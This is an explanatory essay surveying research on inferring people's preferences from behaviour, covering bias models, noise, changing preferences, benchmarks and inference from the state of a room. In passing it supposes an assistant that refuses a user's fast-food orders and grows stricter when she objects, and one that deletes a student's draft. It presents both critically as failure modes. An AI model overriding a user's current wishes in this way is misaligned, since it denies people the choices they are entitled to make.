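Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were sensible by asking people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 judges had already seen the diner go to the café twice and knew the diner was well informed. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 judges had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation below both.

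The third experiment is the most relevant to inferring preferences. The diner ate donuts on two walks and took the long road to the café on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, because someone who takes a detour to avoid donuts probably doesn't think donuts are best. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent agreed. Counting visits would instead suggest a preference for donuts. A version of the model without temptation also inferred that preference, and could explain the café visit only as noise.

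The match between 59 and 54 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because 54 per cent means that 27 of the 50 judges chose the café, which is compatible with an even split. Even a perfect match would show only that the model's assumptions are the same as those people make about each other. Evans and colleagues recognised this and listed finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

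They also had to assume which part of the model was the preference, and they chose the value of each restaurant before discounting. This makes the ranking from far away the true one and the ranking at the door an error. They assumed that these values stayed the same from one walk to the next, which ruled out the possibility that a diner had gone off vegetarian food between walks.

Researchers have since applied the approach to other errors. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate which objects a driver tends to notice or overlook. They tested the method on AI agents driving in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, so it remains to be seen how well it works on people.

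False beliefs also matter when AI systems are trained on human comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. The annotator might choose the cliff if they think the car drives perfectly, and the inland route if they think it is clumsy. In a study, changing what human annotators believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their comparisons. An annotator who switched from the cliff to the inland route halfway through a job might still want the same thing but have learned how badly the car drives.

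### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

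Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the reward function. Since behaviour alone can't determine both, they needed some assumptions:

- People plan in the same way in similar situations.
- Either they are close to optimal, or the observer already knows what they want in some of those situations.

The first assumption is hard to make precise. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah pointed out that a list of special cases, one for each situation, would technically count as a single way of planning. The researchers used one neural network for all situations and relied on such networks' tendency to find simple patterns.

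Knowing what people want can be feasible in some situations. For example, Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one if people want to win and maximise expected utility.

The experiments used simulated people in small mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned optimally. Others were naive or sophisticated discounters, saw only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers compared two ways of training a network to model how these people planned. In the first, they trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then froze it and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted it to fit the observed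 behaviour while inferring the rewards.

The table gives the reward that an optimal planner earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible.

| Simulated person | Network trained to assume optimal choice | Network trained to assume Boltzmann choice | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start | Exact planner, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
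| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Optimal but noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain was small compared with the loss from using a neural network to plan. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for an optimal simulated person, while the learned planners recovered between 86 and 89 per cent. The exact algorithm did nearly as well for most of the biased people, even though it had no model of their biases. But the table shows that this advantage disappeared once the simulated people were noisy.

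The loss from neural planning was measured with the networks of 2019, so it may be a poor guide to what is possible now. Another of their results is likely to stay relevant for longer. When they kept a single network for all the mazes but dropped the second assumption, training the planner and rewards together from scratch, the system predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's moves in new mazes, more than any other method. Yet the rewards it inferred earned less than 3 per cent of what was available. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, the fewest of any method, but inferred the best rewards. Accuracy is a harsh measure because several moves are often equally good, but the reversal still supports Christiano's point that better prediction does not give an observer a model of people's errors.

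*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes training a system to infer a reward function directly from behaviour, however poor, without a separate planner. This avoids having to specify the bias, but training needs examples in which the reward function is already known. The result also depends on new people erring in much the same ways as the people in those examples.

### People who are still learning

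Behaviour can also change because someone is finding out what their options are like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that an observer can sometimes learn more from such a person than from an expert.

Their simplest example has two buttons that each dispense an apple or a banana. Suppose each button gives either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour a button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. An observer can learn more from a newcomer, whose choices may change in response to the fruit they get. Suppose the newcomer presses a button and gets an apple. Let the fruit they like be worth 1 and the other −1, and suppose one try moves their estimate of the button halfway, to 0.5 or −0.5. With the Boltzmann β at 2, they will press the same button again with probability 0.73 if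 they like apples and 0.27 if they don't. An observer who started at even odds and saw them press it again would be 73 per cent confident that they like apples.

This works only if the observer knows that the person is learning. Giles and Chan simulated people in a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm. For one type of learner, the true reward function still got a probability of at least 20 per cent across most of the settings they tried.

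All of these results came from simulations, and experts revealed more than learners when the simulated people chose very reliably. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from 2026, considers two kinds of learner. The first are people whose choices approach the Boltzmann rule over time, and the second are people whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. For each kind, the paper proves either that certain inference methods work or that no such guarantee is possible.

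Real learners may not improve this way. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) objects that work on imperfect demonstrators usually treats people's errors as temporary, as though more data would correct them. People with confirmation bias give more weight to feedback that confirms what they already believe, so experience may strengthen a false belief. An observer who assumed they had learned from experience would mistake the resulting habit for a preference.

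### When the bias model is wrong

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) gives an example in which leaving out a bias reverses the conclusion. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. So after six days of procrastination, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that the person doesn't care about the paper. When the person finally does the work, that observer attributes the whole episode to noise and returns to roughly their initial beliefs. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

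A mistake like this doesn't necessarily show up in the data. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. The right theory could predict all of them, but if it gets a few details of the plan wrong, it will fit the data less well than the wrong one. Their other example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but we still wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes.

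No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors about what people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range, it is possible to construct a person who behaves as closely as we like to the assumed model but for whom this happens. The construction is contrived, since this person deviates from the model at exactly the choices the observer happened to see.

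The second answer is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, and c is a constant that depends on how sharply the choices distinguish one reward function from another. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The main condition is that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again.

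That rules out some sophisticated planners. Suppose we remove the nearer donut shop from the diner's map. If the café is worth less than 10, a sophisticated diner takes the short road and has a donut. Between 10 and 18, they take the long road to avoid temptation. Above 18, they take the short road again, because they know they will walk past the shop without stopping. The short road becomes less likely and then more likely as the café's value rises, so the guarantee does not cover this diner.

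Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a game in which they steered a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for near-perfect pilots would have misjudged where the pad was. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is good evidence that better models of people's errors help when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, as they do here, because the crashes don't reflect a change in what the players want. The researchers also assumed that, with the right model, the data would point to a single reward function.

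### When the bias model is right

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this assumption usually fails for people who discount hyperbolically. In its example, a person can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). They can also go home at any point before exercising, which is worth 0. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person predicts this and never joins.

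Now compare the naive member with somebody else, who likes being a member and gets nothing out of exercise:

| | Naive member who values fitness | Naive member who likes joining |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of joining over going home | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, once a member | −1 | −1 |

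The advantages are the same at both decisions, so the Boltzmann rule gives both people identical choice probabilities, whatever their β. Even an observer who knew exactly how each of them discounts could never tell them apart by watching their choices. But without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 to the first person, who would benefit from a push to get to the gym, while the second is best off holding a membership and staying at home.

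Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing happens in nearly every environment of limited length. Unless the observed person already gives the next step the same weight as an unbiased person would, some other reward function produces exactly the same behaviour with the bias but different behaviour without it. This is a serious limitation, because the purpose of modelling the bias is to correct it.

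It applies to one environment at a time, and the two people might respond differently to another offer. Suppose the gym also sold a membership with a compulsory first session. The naive person who values fitness would be indifferent between the two memberships, since they expect to exercise anyway, but the person who likes joining would avoid the new one.

### When every change counts as an error

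A model with a fixed reward function can explain a lasting change in behaviour only by treating some of the behaviour as a mistake, and the modeller's choice of bias determines which behaviour that is. When the tea drinker switches to coffee, an observer who assumes that people learn will treat the earlier tea drinking as the mistake, while one who assumes that people give in to temptation will treat the coffee as the mistake and keep bringing tea.

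A system can keep acting on old preferences even if it has no model of bias. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well AI systems keep track of users, includes cases in which a short-term preference has expired. The weakest system, which looked up stored facts about the user, relied on the outdated preference 51.4 per cent of the time. A clear correction from the user might fix this record-keeping error, but a system that models bias could attribute the correction to bias and disregard it.

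Suppose Alice chooses healthy dinners for a year. A healthy dinner is worth 12 to her, but she feels the benefit two days later. Fast food is worth 6, and she feels that benefit immediately. If her discount rate k is 0.25 per day, the healthy dinner is worth 12/(1 + 0.25 × 2) = 8 when she orders, so she picks it. Then she comes to care more about enjoying her meals, and the worth of fast food to her rises to 14. She starts ordering it every evening.

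Her assistant uses a model in which the strength of her discounting can change but her preferences can't. The assistant can fit the new orders by raising k to 1, which reduces the value of the healthy dinner to 12/3 = 4, below the 6 it still assigns to fast food. Under this model, Alice has become more impulsive and each refusal leaves her 6 points better off, though by her own current ranking it leaves her 2 points worse off. If she argues or orders from another restaurant, the assistant will take this as further evidence of impulsiveness and become stricter.

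Her plans for next week should reveal the mistake. With k at 1, the model values fast food a week away at 6/8 = 0.75 and a healthy dinner at 12/10 = 1.2, so it predicts that she will plan on the healthy dinner, but she plans on fast food. However, the developers could repair the model by adding another bias, for example that she plans while hungry, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some planner will always fit.

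Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to genuine change and 99 per cent to temptation, and expects Alice's plans to follow her ranking four times out of five. Each fast-food plan is then four times as likely if her preferences have changed as if they haven't, so ten in a row would raise the odds of a change from 1 to 99 to about 10,000 to 1. If the prior probability of a change were zero, no number of fast-food plans would raise it.

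## Methods that let the preference change, and the problem of noise

An observer who accepts that preferences can change also has to specify how they change. In a drifting model, the reward function changes a little at every step, as when a taste for sweet things fades over years. In a switching model, the person has a few reward functions and jumps between them. Both models need a smoothness setting, which is how much change the observer expects. The less change the observer expects, the more they attribute variation in behaviour to noise rather than to a change in preferences.

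### Rewards that drift

A basic drifting model has two parts:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + a random step of typical size s

P(choice at time t) follows the Boltzmann rule, with rewards set by wₜ

Here wₜ is the weight the person gives to each feature of an option at time t. A smaller s makes large steps less likely.

The tea drinker shows how much depends on s. They picked tea on 8 days out of 10 in the first month and on 2 out of 10 in the second. Suppose their preference can move once, between the two months, and the Boltzmann β is 1. These are the estimates that fit best:

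| Typical change expected, s | Tea's advantage, first month | Tea's advantage, second month | Implied chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 50%, then 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 57%, then 43% |
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 66%, then 34% |
| 3 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 77%, then 23% |
| No limit | 1.39 | −1.39 | 80%, then 20% |

The 20 choices are the same in every row. When s is 0.1, the observer infers that the person was indifferent and happened to choose a run of teas and then a run of coffees, but when s is 3, the observer infers that the person came to like tea less.

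With a long enough record, an observer can pick the value of s that best predicts later choices. That value describes how much the person's behaviour changes, whatever the cause. A café that kept changing its posters would raise s, just as a person whose tastes kept changing would.

Some methods have the same setting in another form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that updates its estimate of the reward function with a constant step size as new evidence arrives. If the steps shrank over time, the algorithm would eventually stop responding to new behaviour. Constant steps let it follow a reward function that jumps at unknown times, but larger steps also make it follow more of the noise.

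Son and colleagues (2024) train language models on people's comparisons and give recent choices more weight, according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an observer of the tea drinker cuts the weight of each past choice by 10 per cent each day. After the ten days of mostly coffee, coffee makes up about 64 per cent of the weighted record. With a cut of 20 per cent a day, it makes up 74 per cent, but a few odd mornings would also move the estimate a long way.

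### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applied a drifting model to American records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. In a contextual bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with visible features and learns from the results which features matter. Here the options were the patients waiting when a liver arrived, and the model tracked how much weight allocation decisions gave to eight features. One setting limited how far the weights could plausibly move between decisions, and another allowed for scatter around their current level.

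The estimates matched some known events, although the method had no information about them. Two blood measures, INR (clotting) and creatinine (kidney function), had little importance in 2000, but their importance then rose sharply. In 2002 the transplant system had introduced a severity score that weighted both heavily. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. A third component of the score, bilirubin, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest clinical reasons for the delay, but they came up with these reasons after seeing the result.

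These results don't show that doctors came to want different things. Hüyük and colleagues interpret the changing weights as changes in doctors' beliefs about which transplants work well, with the true reward function staying fixed. Much of the shift could also reflect compliance with new rules, which is a change in doctors' circumstances rather than their preferences. The model estimates when behaviour changed and by how much, but explaining the change requires other evidence.

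They also tested the method on simulated decision-makers whose true weights they knew. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights.

| What the observer assumes | Weights never change | Weights jump once | Weights move steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Separate weights for each tenth of the record | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.386 |
| Separate weights for every decision | 1.168 | 1.117 | 1.103 |
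| Drifting weights | 0.201 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Letting the weights change freely was far worse than assuming that they never change, because the observer mistook every accident for a new preference. The drifting model did well because it used neighbouring decisions as evidence about each other. It also handled the sudden jump, although its smoothness assumption made such a jump improbable. Its small advantage in the first column means little, since the fixed-weight results varied widely across the five runs.

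### Rewards that switch

In a switching model, the person has K reward functions, and a hidden variable z records which one is active:

P(choice at time t) follows the Boltzmann rule, with rewards set by r_z

P(z changes before the next choice) = h

The smoothness setting is now h, the probability of a switch. Suppose the tea drinker has a "tea" function, under which they pick tea 80 per cent of the time, and a "coffee" function, under which they pick coffee 80 per cent of the time. They have followed the tea function for weeks and then order coffee. Each coffee in a row is four times as probable if they have switched, but the odds of a switch before counting any coffees are only h to 1 − h. If h is 0.1, two coffees in a row make a switch the more probable explanation. If h is 0.01 it takes four, and if h is 0.001 it takes five. A single coffee would be enough only if h were above 0.2.

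Much of the recent work on switching models concerns animals. In one widely used dataset, ten thirsty mice explored a dark maze for seven hours and could drink at one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* models an animal's reward as a blend of "goal maps", each of which gives every location a score. The blend can drift over time, such as from water towards home. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides long sequences of behaviour into short stretches, each with its own reward function. It also lets the reward depend on what the animal did earlier, since a mouse that has just drunk has less reason to go back to the water.

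Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to work out from an animal's history which reward function is active. They tested this on a simulated agent that heads for a goal and becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. After three barriers, the chance of giving up is 45 per cent. A model with a constant h can't represent this, because h doesn't depend on how many barriers the agent has met. On the mouse data, the network recovered three reward functions, for seeking water, going home and exploring, and predicted unseen moves better than Ke and colleagues' method.

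Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching in the mouse experiment but not in their other experiments. With the penalties, the mice's behaviour fell into long stretches whose boundaries matched visits to the water and to the home area. Comparing boundaries with events is a sensible way to set smoothness when such events are on record, but no visible event marks the evening when Alice stopped caring about her diet.

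When the reward can change at any time, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, the tea drinker's preferences could have changed every time they ordered a different drink. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the ambiguity by finding the explanation with the fewest switches. This assumes that people's preferences change as rarely as their behaviour allows, and someone who really does have strict days and lenient days would violate that assumption.

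A switch in these models isn't necessarily a genuine preference change either. When a mouse drinks and then leaves the water, a taste shock (its thirst) has ended, and a single fixed reward function that includes thirst would describe the behavior equally well.

### Asking the same moral question ten times

To set smoothness sensibly, an observer needs to know how much people's answers vary when nothing important has changed. Keswani and colleagues studied this variation in moral judgements by showing people pairs of hypothetical patients and asking which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, child dependents, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes.

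The study planned five sessions of 60 comparisons each, and the sessions were about two days apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed may well have been more careful than those who dropped out.

Six cases were repeated twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time to make the cases hard to recognise. In the two easiest cases, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In the two hardest, each patient was better on four. People changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

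For each person and case, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

This measure ranges from 0.5 to 1. Someone who saw a case ten times and answered by coin toss each time would average about 0.62, because the measure is the share of answers that match the more common one.

Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of the choices. Someone who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times would score 0.5, the same as someone who alternated, even though the first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems undecided. The repeats within each session could help tell these cases apart, because a person who changed their mind between sessions should choose consistently within each session but differently across sessions.

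The other measure, model stability, concerns the person's whole way of deciding. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session and another to their answers from a different session. They then checked how often the two models agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

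If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would give 50 per cent, the result is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (a weak correlation of −0.12). If the differences were pure noise, neighbouring sessions would disagree as much as distant ones, so something drifted in at least some people.

Keswani and colleagues also argue that the changed answers were not just random noise, because people changed more often on cases they found difficult, when they used more features, and to a smaller extent when they took longer. I don't think the link with difficulty supports this. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person with fixed preferences will also change their answer more often when two options are close in value. Someone who favoured one patient as strongly as the tea drinker favoured tea would pick the other patient one time in five, which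 is the top of the range in the study.

### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Model of the person's decisions | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
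| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

AI models made more errors when predicting the answers of people who were unstable on both measures than of people who were stable on both. The gap in error rates was 16 percentage points when each person had their own neural network, and 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. The GPT-2 model was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

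Noise alone could cause such a gap. If someone gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, no model can predict more than 80 per cent of their answers, however fixed their preferences are. Errors that rise over time are better evidence of change, because steady noise would not produce this pattern. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth fell just short of statistical significance.

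The evidence that this group kept reweighting the features is less convincing. The measure is a running total of squared changes in the weights from session to session, so it can only go up. It would rise even for someone with fixed preferences, because two sets of 60 noisy answers never give exactly the same weights.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in preference, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention. Ignoring legitimate changes would hold people to views they had rejected on reflection, while following the other kind could send a kidney to a different patient because someone was bored when they made a choice. Giving recent choices more weight suits people who have reconsidered, but methods that are robust to noise are a better fit for people who are merely inconsistent.

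The same pattern of choices can have different causes, which are hard to tell apart. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case the system should use their earlier judgements. Or they may have worked out what they cared about over several hundred comparisons, in which case it should use their later ones. People who kept using many features may not have settled views yet, or may believe that a decision like this deserves every consideration. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which explanation fits an individual from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to collect people's reasons too. They also note that their study lasted only days and that its participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients.

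### How noise can look like a change

Noise can also produce an apparent change with a clear direction, which is easier to mistake for a real one. Psychologists have long tested whether making a choice changes what people like. They ask a person to rate some items, offer a choice between two that the person rated about equally, and then ask for new ratings. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall. Psychologists usually took this to mean that people come to like what they have chosen, but *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) proved that the pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

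Suppose someone's true liking is 6 for poster A and 5 for poster B. Each rating they give is one point too low, exactly right or one point too high, with equal probability. The experimenter looks for a pair with equal ratings, which can come about in two ways:

| First ratings | What went wrong | Average second ratings | Average change, A | Average change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5 | A's rating was too low | A 6, B 5 | +1 | 0 |
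| Both 6 | B's rating was too high | A 6, B 5 | 0 | −1 |

In both cases, A gains a point relative to B. If the person chooses the poster they like more four times out of five, the chosen poster gains an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points relative to the rejected one. This happens even though their liking for the posters didn't change, because the choice reflects a preference that the tied ratings didn't show.

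To correct for this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The same pattern appeared in their ratings, even though the choice came too late to affect them. Choosing may still change preferences, but only the part of the effect that exceeds this baseline is evidence that it does.

An assistant could make the same mistake if it intervened when someone's behaviour was at its most unusual. Suppose it suggests a salad whenever Alice has had three unhealthy dinners in a row. Her next few dinners will probably be healthier even if she ignores the suggestion, because a bad run is usually partly chance. To measure the suggestion's effect, the assistant would need to compare those dinners with the ones that followed similar runs when it said nothing.

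### Where tests of AI models draw the line

Anyone who tests whether AI models can track preferences has to decide what counts as a change. For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues used their survey of planned events and set the threshold at three points. At least two of a person's six ratings, but not all six, had to move that far. The share of events that qualified depended heavily on this threshold:

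| Minimum movement | Events that count as changing preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The noise from the poster example shows why a high threshold is sensible. If every rating could be one point too low, right or one point too high, about 40 per cent of events would pass the two-point threshold without any change of preference, but none would pass the three-point one. The same noise would put 89 per cent of events past the one-point threshold, so real ratings are probably steadier on most days. On a bad day they may be much less steady, and a three-point drop could then still reflect a mood.

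The survey also recorded events that people cancelled or postponed, which Li and colleagues left out of this calculation. Those events could serve the same purpose as Chen and Risen's second group. If ratings changed almost as much when the event never happened, the event did not cause most of the change.

With the simulated users, Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model in the main test, answered 51.3 per cent of questions about changed preferences correctly and 54.8 per cent of questions about unchanged ones. The averages for all 25 models were 25.1 and 27.9 per cent. So the models did worse after a change, but most of their errors had other causes. The scores understate how models would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the user's history.

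The language models made surprisingly little use of repetition. A drifting or switching model would become more confident of a change each time the user expressed the new preference. For two of the three sets of simulated users, the language models were less accurate when the new preference appeared more often than the old one. In one of these sets, they scored 20.8 per cent in those cases and 34.4 per cent when the old preference appeared more often.

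Searching the history for relevant passages did not help either. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the ten messages that best matched the question's keywords, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. A message about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention how the user likes to receive advice, so a search for advice is unlikely to find it. People can usually make the connection. When annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7 per cent of 60 test cases, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

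*PersonaMem-v3* uses real, noisy behaviour to construct 200 users with about 30 days of history each. The data came from more than a million records of social media activity, pooled and resampled to protect people's privacy. Isolated contradictions were treated as noise and repeated ones as a possible change. A lasting preference required 20 points of explicit evidence, such as likes, or 50 points of implicit evidence, such as lingering on a post, while a short-term interest required only 3 points. The developers say they found these thresholds empirically for this dataset.

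Of the 1,554 interests followed over time, 77 per cent were steady, 13 per cent were fading, 8 per cent were growing and about 1 per cent were brief bursts. These shares depend on the thresholds, just as the tea drinker's estimated change depends on s. A month of data can't show whether a growing interest is a new taste or a fad.

GPT-5.5 did best on the questions about expired preferences when it kept written notes about the user. It scored about 80 per cent and relied on the outdated preference in 25.7 per cent of cases. The same model scored 73.1 per cent when given the full history. Systems that searched the user's files, including one based on Claude Opus 4.8, scored around 65 per cent and used outdated preferences in 37 to 40 per cent of cases. They could find the old evidence but often failed to determine whether it still applied.

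Many of the expired preferences were tied to a task, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise. Someone whose car has arrived no longer wants advice on shipping it, but their ranking of outcomes may be unchanged. A system could therefore score well by detecting when tasks are finished, without being able to tell whether Alice's fast food was a lapse or a new preference.

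## Inferring preferences from the state people leave the world in

To notice that someone's preferences have changed, an observer needs some record of what they chose and when. A robot starting work in a person's home has no such record, but it can see the home. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the robot can learn a good deal about what people want just by looking around, because people arrange their homes to suit themselves.

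In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time and could easily have broken it. The robot can infer that she cares about the vase and go round it. It can't infer how she feels about the carpet, which would look the same whether or not she cared about it. Jeon and colleagues describe a room where the carpet is informative. It lies on one of two routes to the goal and is pristine, so people must have been avoiding it.

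People often leave a preference out of their instructions because their surroundings already satisfy it. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would move more carefully, even if they had never been in that situation, because somebody had obviously put a lot of effort into building it. Even a visitor who wanted to knock it down would know that doing so was destructive.

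### How much an intact vase shows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Alice has three routes across the room that are equally good except that one breaks the vase, and that she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If she is indifferent to the vase, she spares it on a single crossing with probability 2/3. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3 units, that probability is 2/(2 + e⁻³), or about 0.976.

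| Crossings so far | Chance the vase is intact if she is indifferent | Chance if she cares | Odds in favour of caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.976 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.132 | 0.884 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.782 | 45 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.612 | 2,000 to 1 |

The evidence builds up quickly because every crossing was another chance to break the vase. If the vase stood in a corner and only one route in a hundred passed it, ten crossings would favour the hypothesis that the person cares about it by only 1.1 to 1.

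An intact vase is also weak evidence of how much Alice cares about it. If breaking it were 6 units worse for her instead of 3, the chance of finding it intact after ten crossings would rise from 0.782 to 0.988, so finding it intact favours the larger value by only 1.3 to 1. A robot could therefore be confident that she wants to keep the vase and still have little idea what she would give up to keep it.

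### Summing over possible pasts

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to everything in the room at once. It describes a state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, w · f(s). It then looks for the weights w that make the observed state, s₀, most probable:

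p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(h | w), summed over every history h that ends in s₀

The probability of a history combines where Alice started, how likely she was to take each action given her weights, and how likely the world was to respond as it did. The vase example has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten routes, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them leave the vase intact. An indifferent Alice is equally likely to follow any of them, so the sum is 1,024/59,049, or about 0.017, as shown in the table.

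RLSP finds the weights by gradient ascent, which means adjusting them a little at a time in whichever direction makes the observed state more probable. The direction is

∇ ln p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(h | s₀, w) · ∇ ln p(h | w)

For each possible history, the algorithm works out which change in the weights would make that history more probable. It then averages these changes, counting a history for more if it is more probable given the room and the current weights. If actions have predictable results and Alice's starting point is known, this simplifies to

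gradient = average features of the histories that end in s₀ − average features of everything a person with weights w might do

In a single crossing with "vase broken" as the only feature, histories that end with an intact vase contain no breakages, while a person with a weight of zero breaks the vase a third of the time. The gradient is 0 − 1/3, so the weight falls below zero. At a weight of −3, the gradient is still about −0.024. The weight would keep falling slowly without end, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes an intact one slightly more probable. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior that favours weights near zero.

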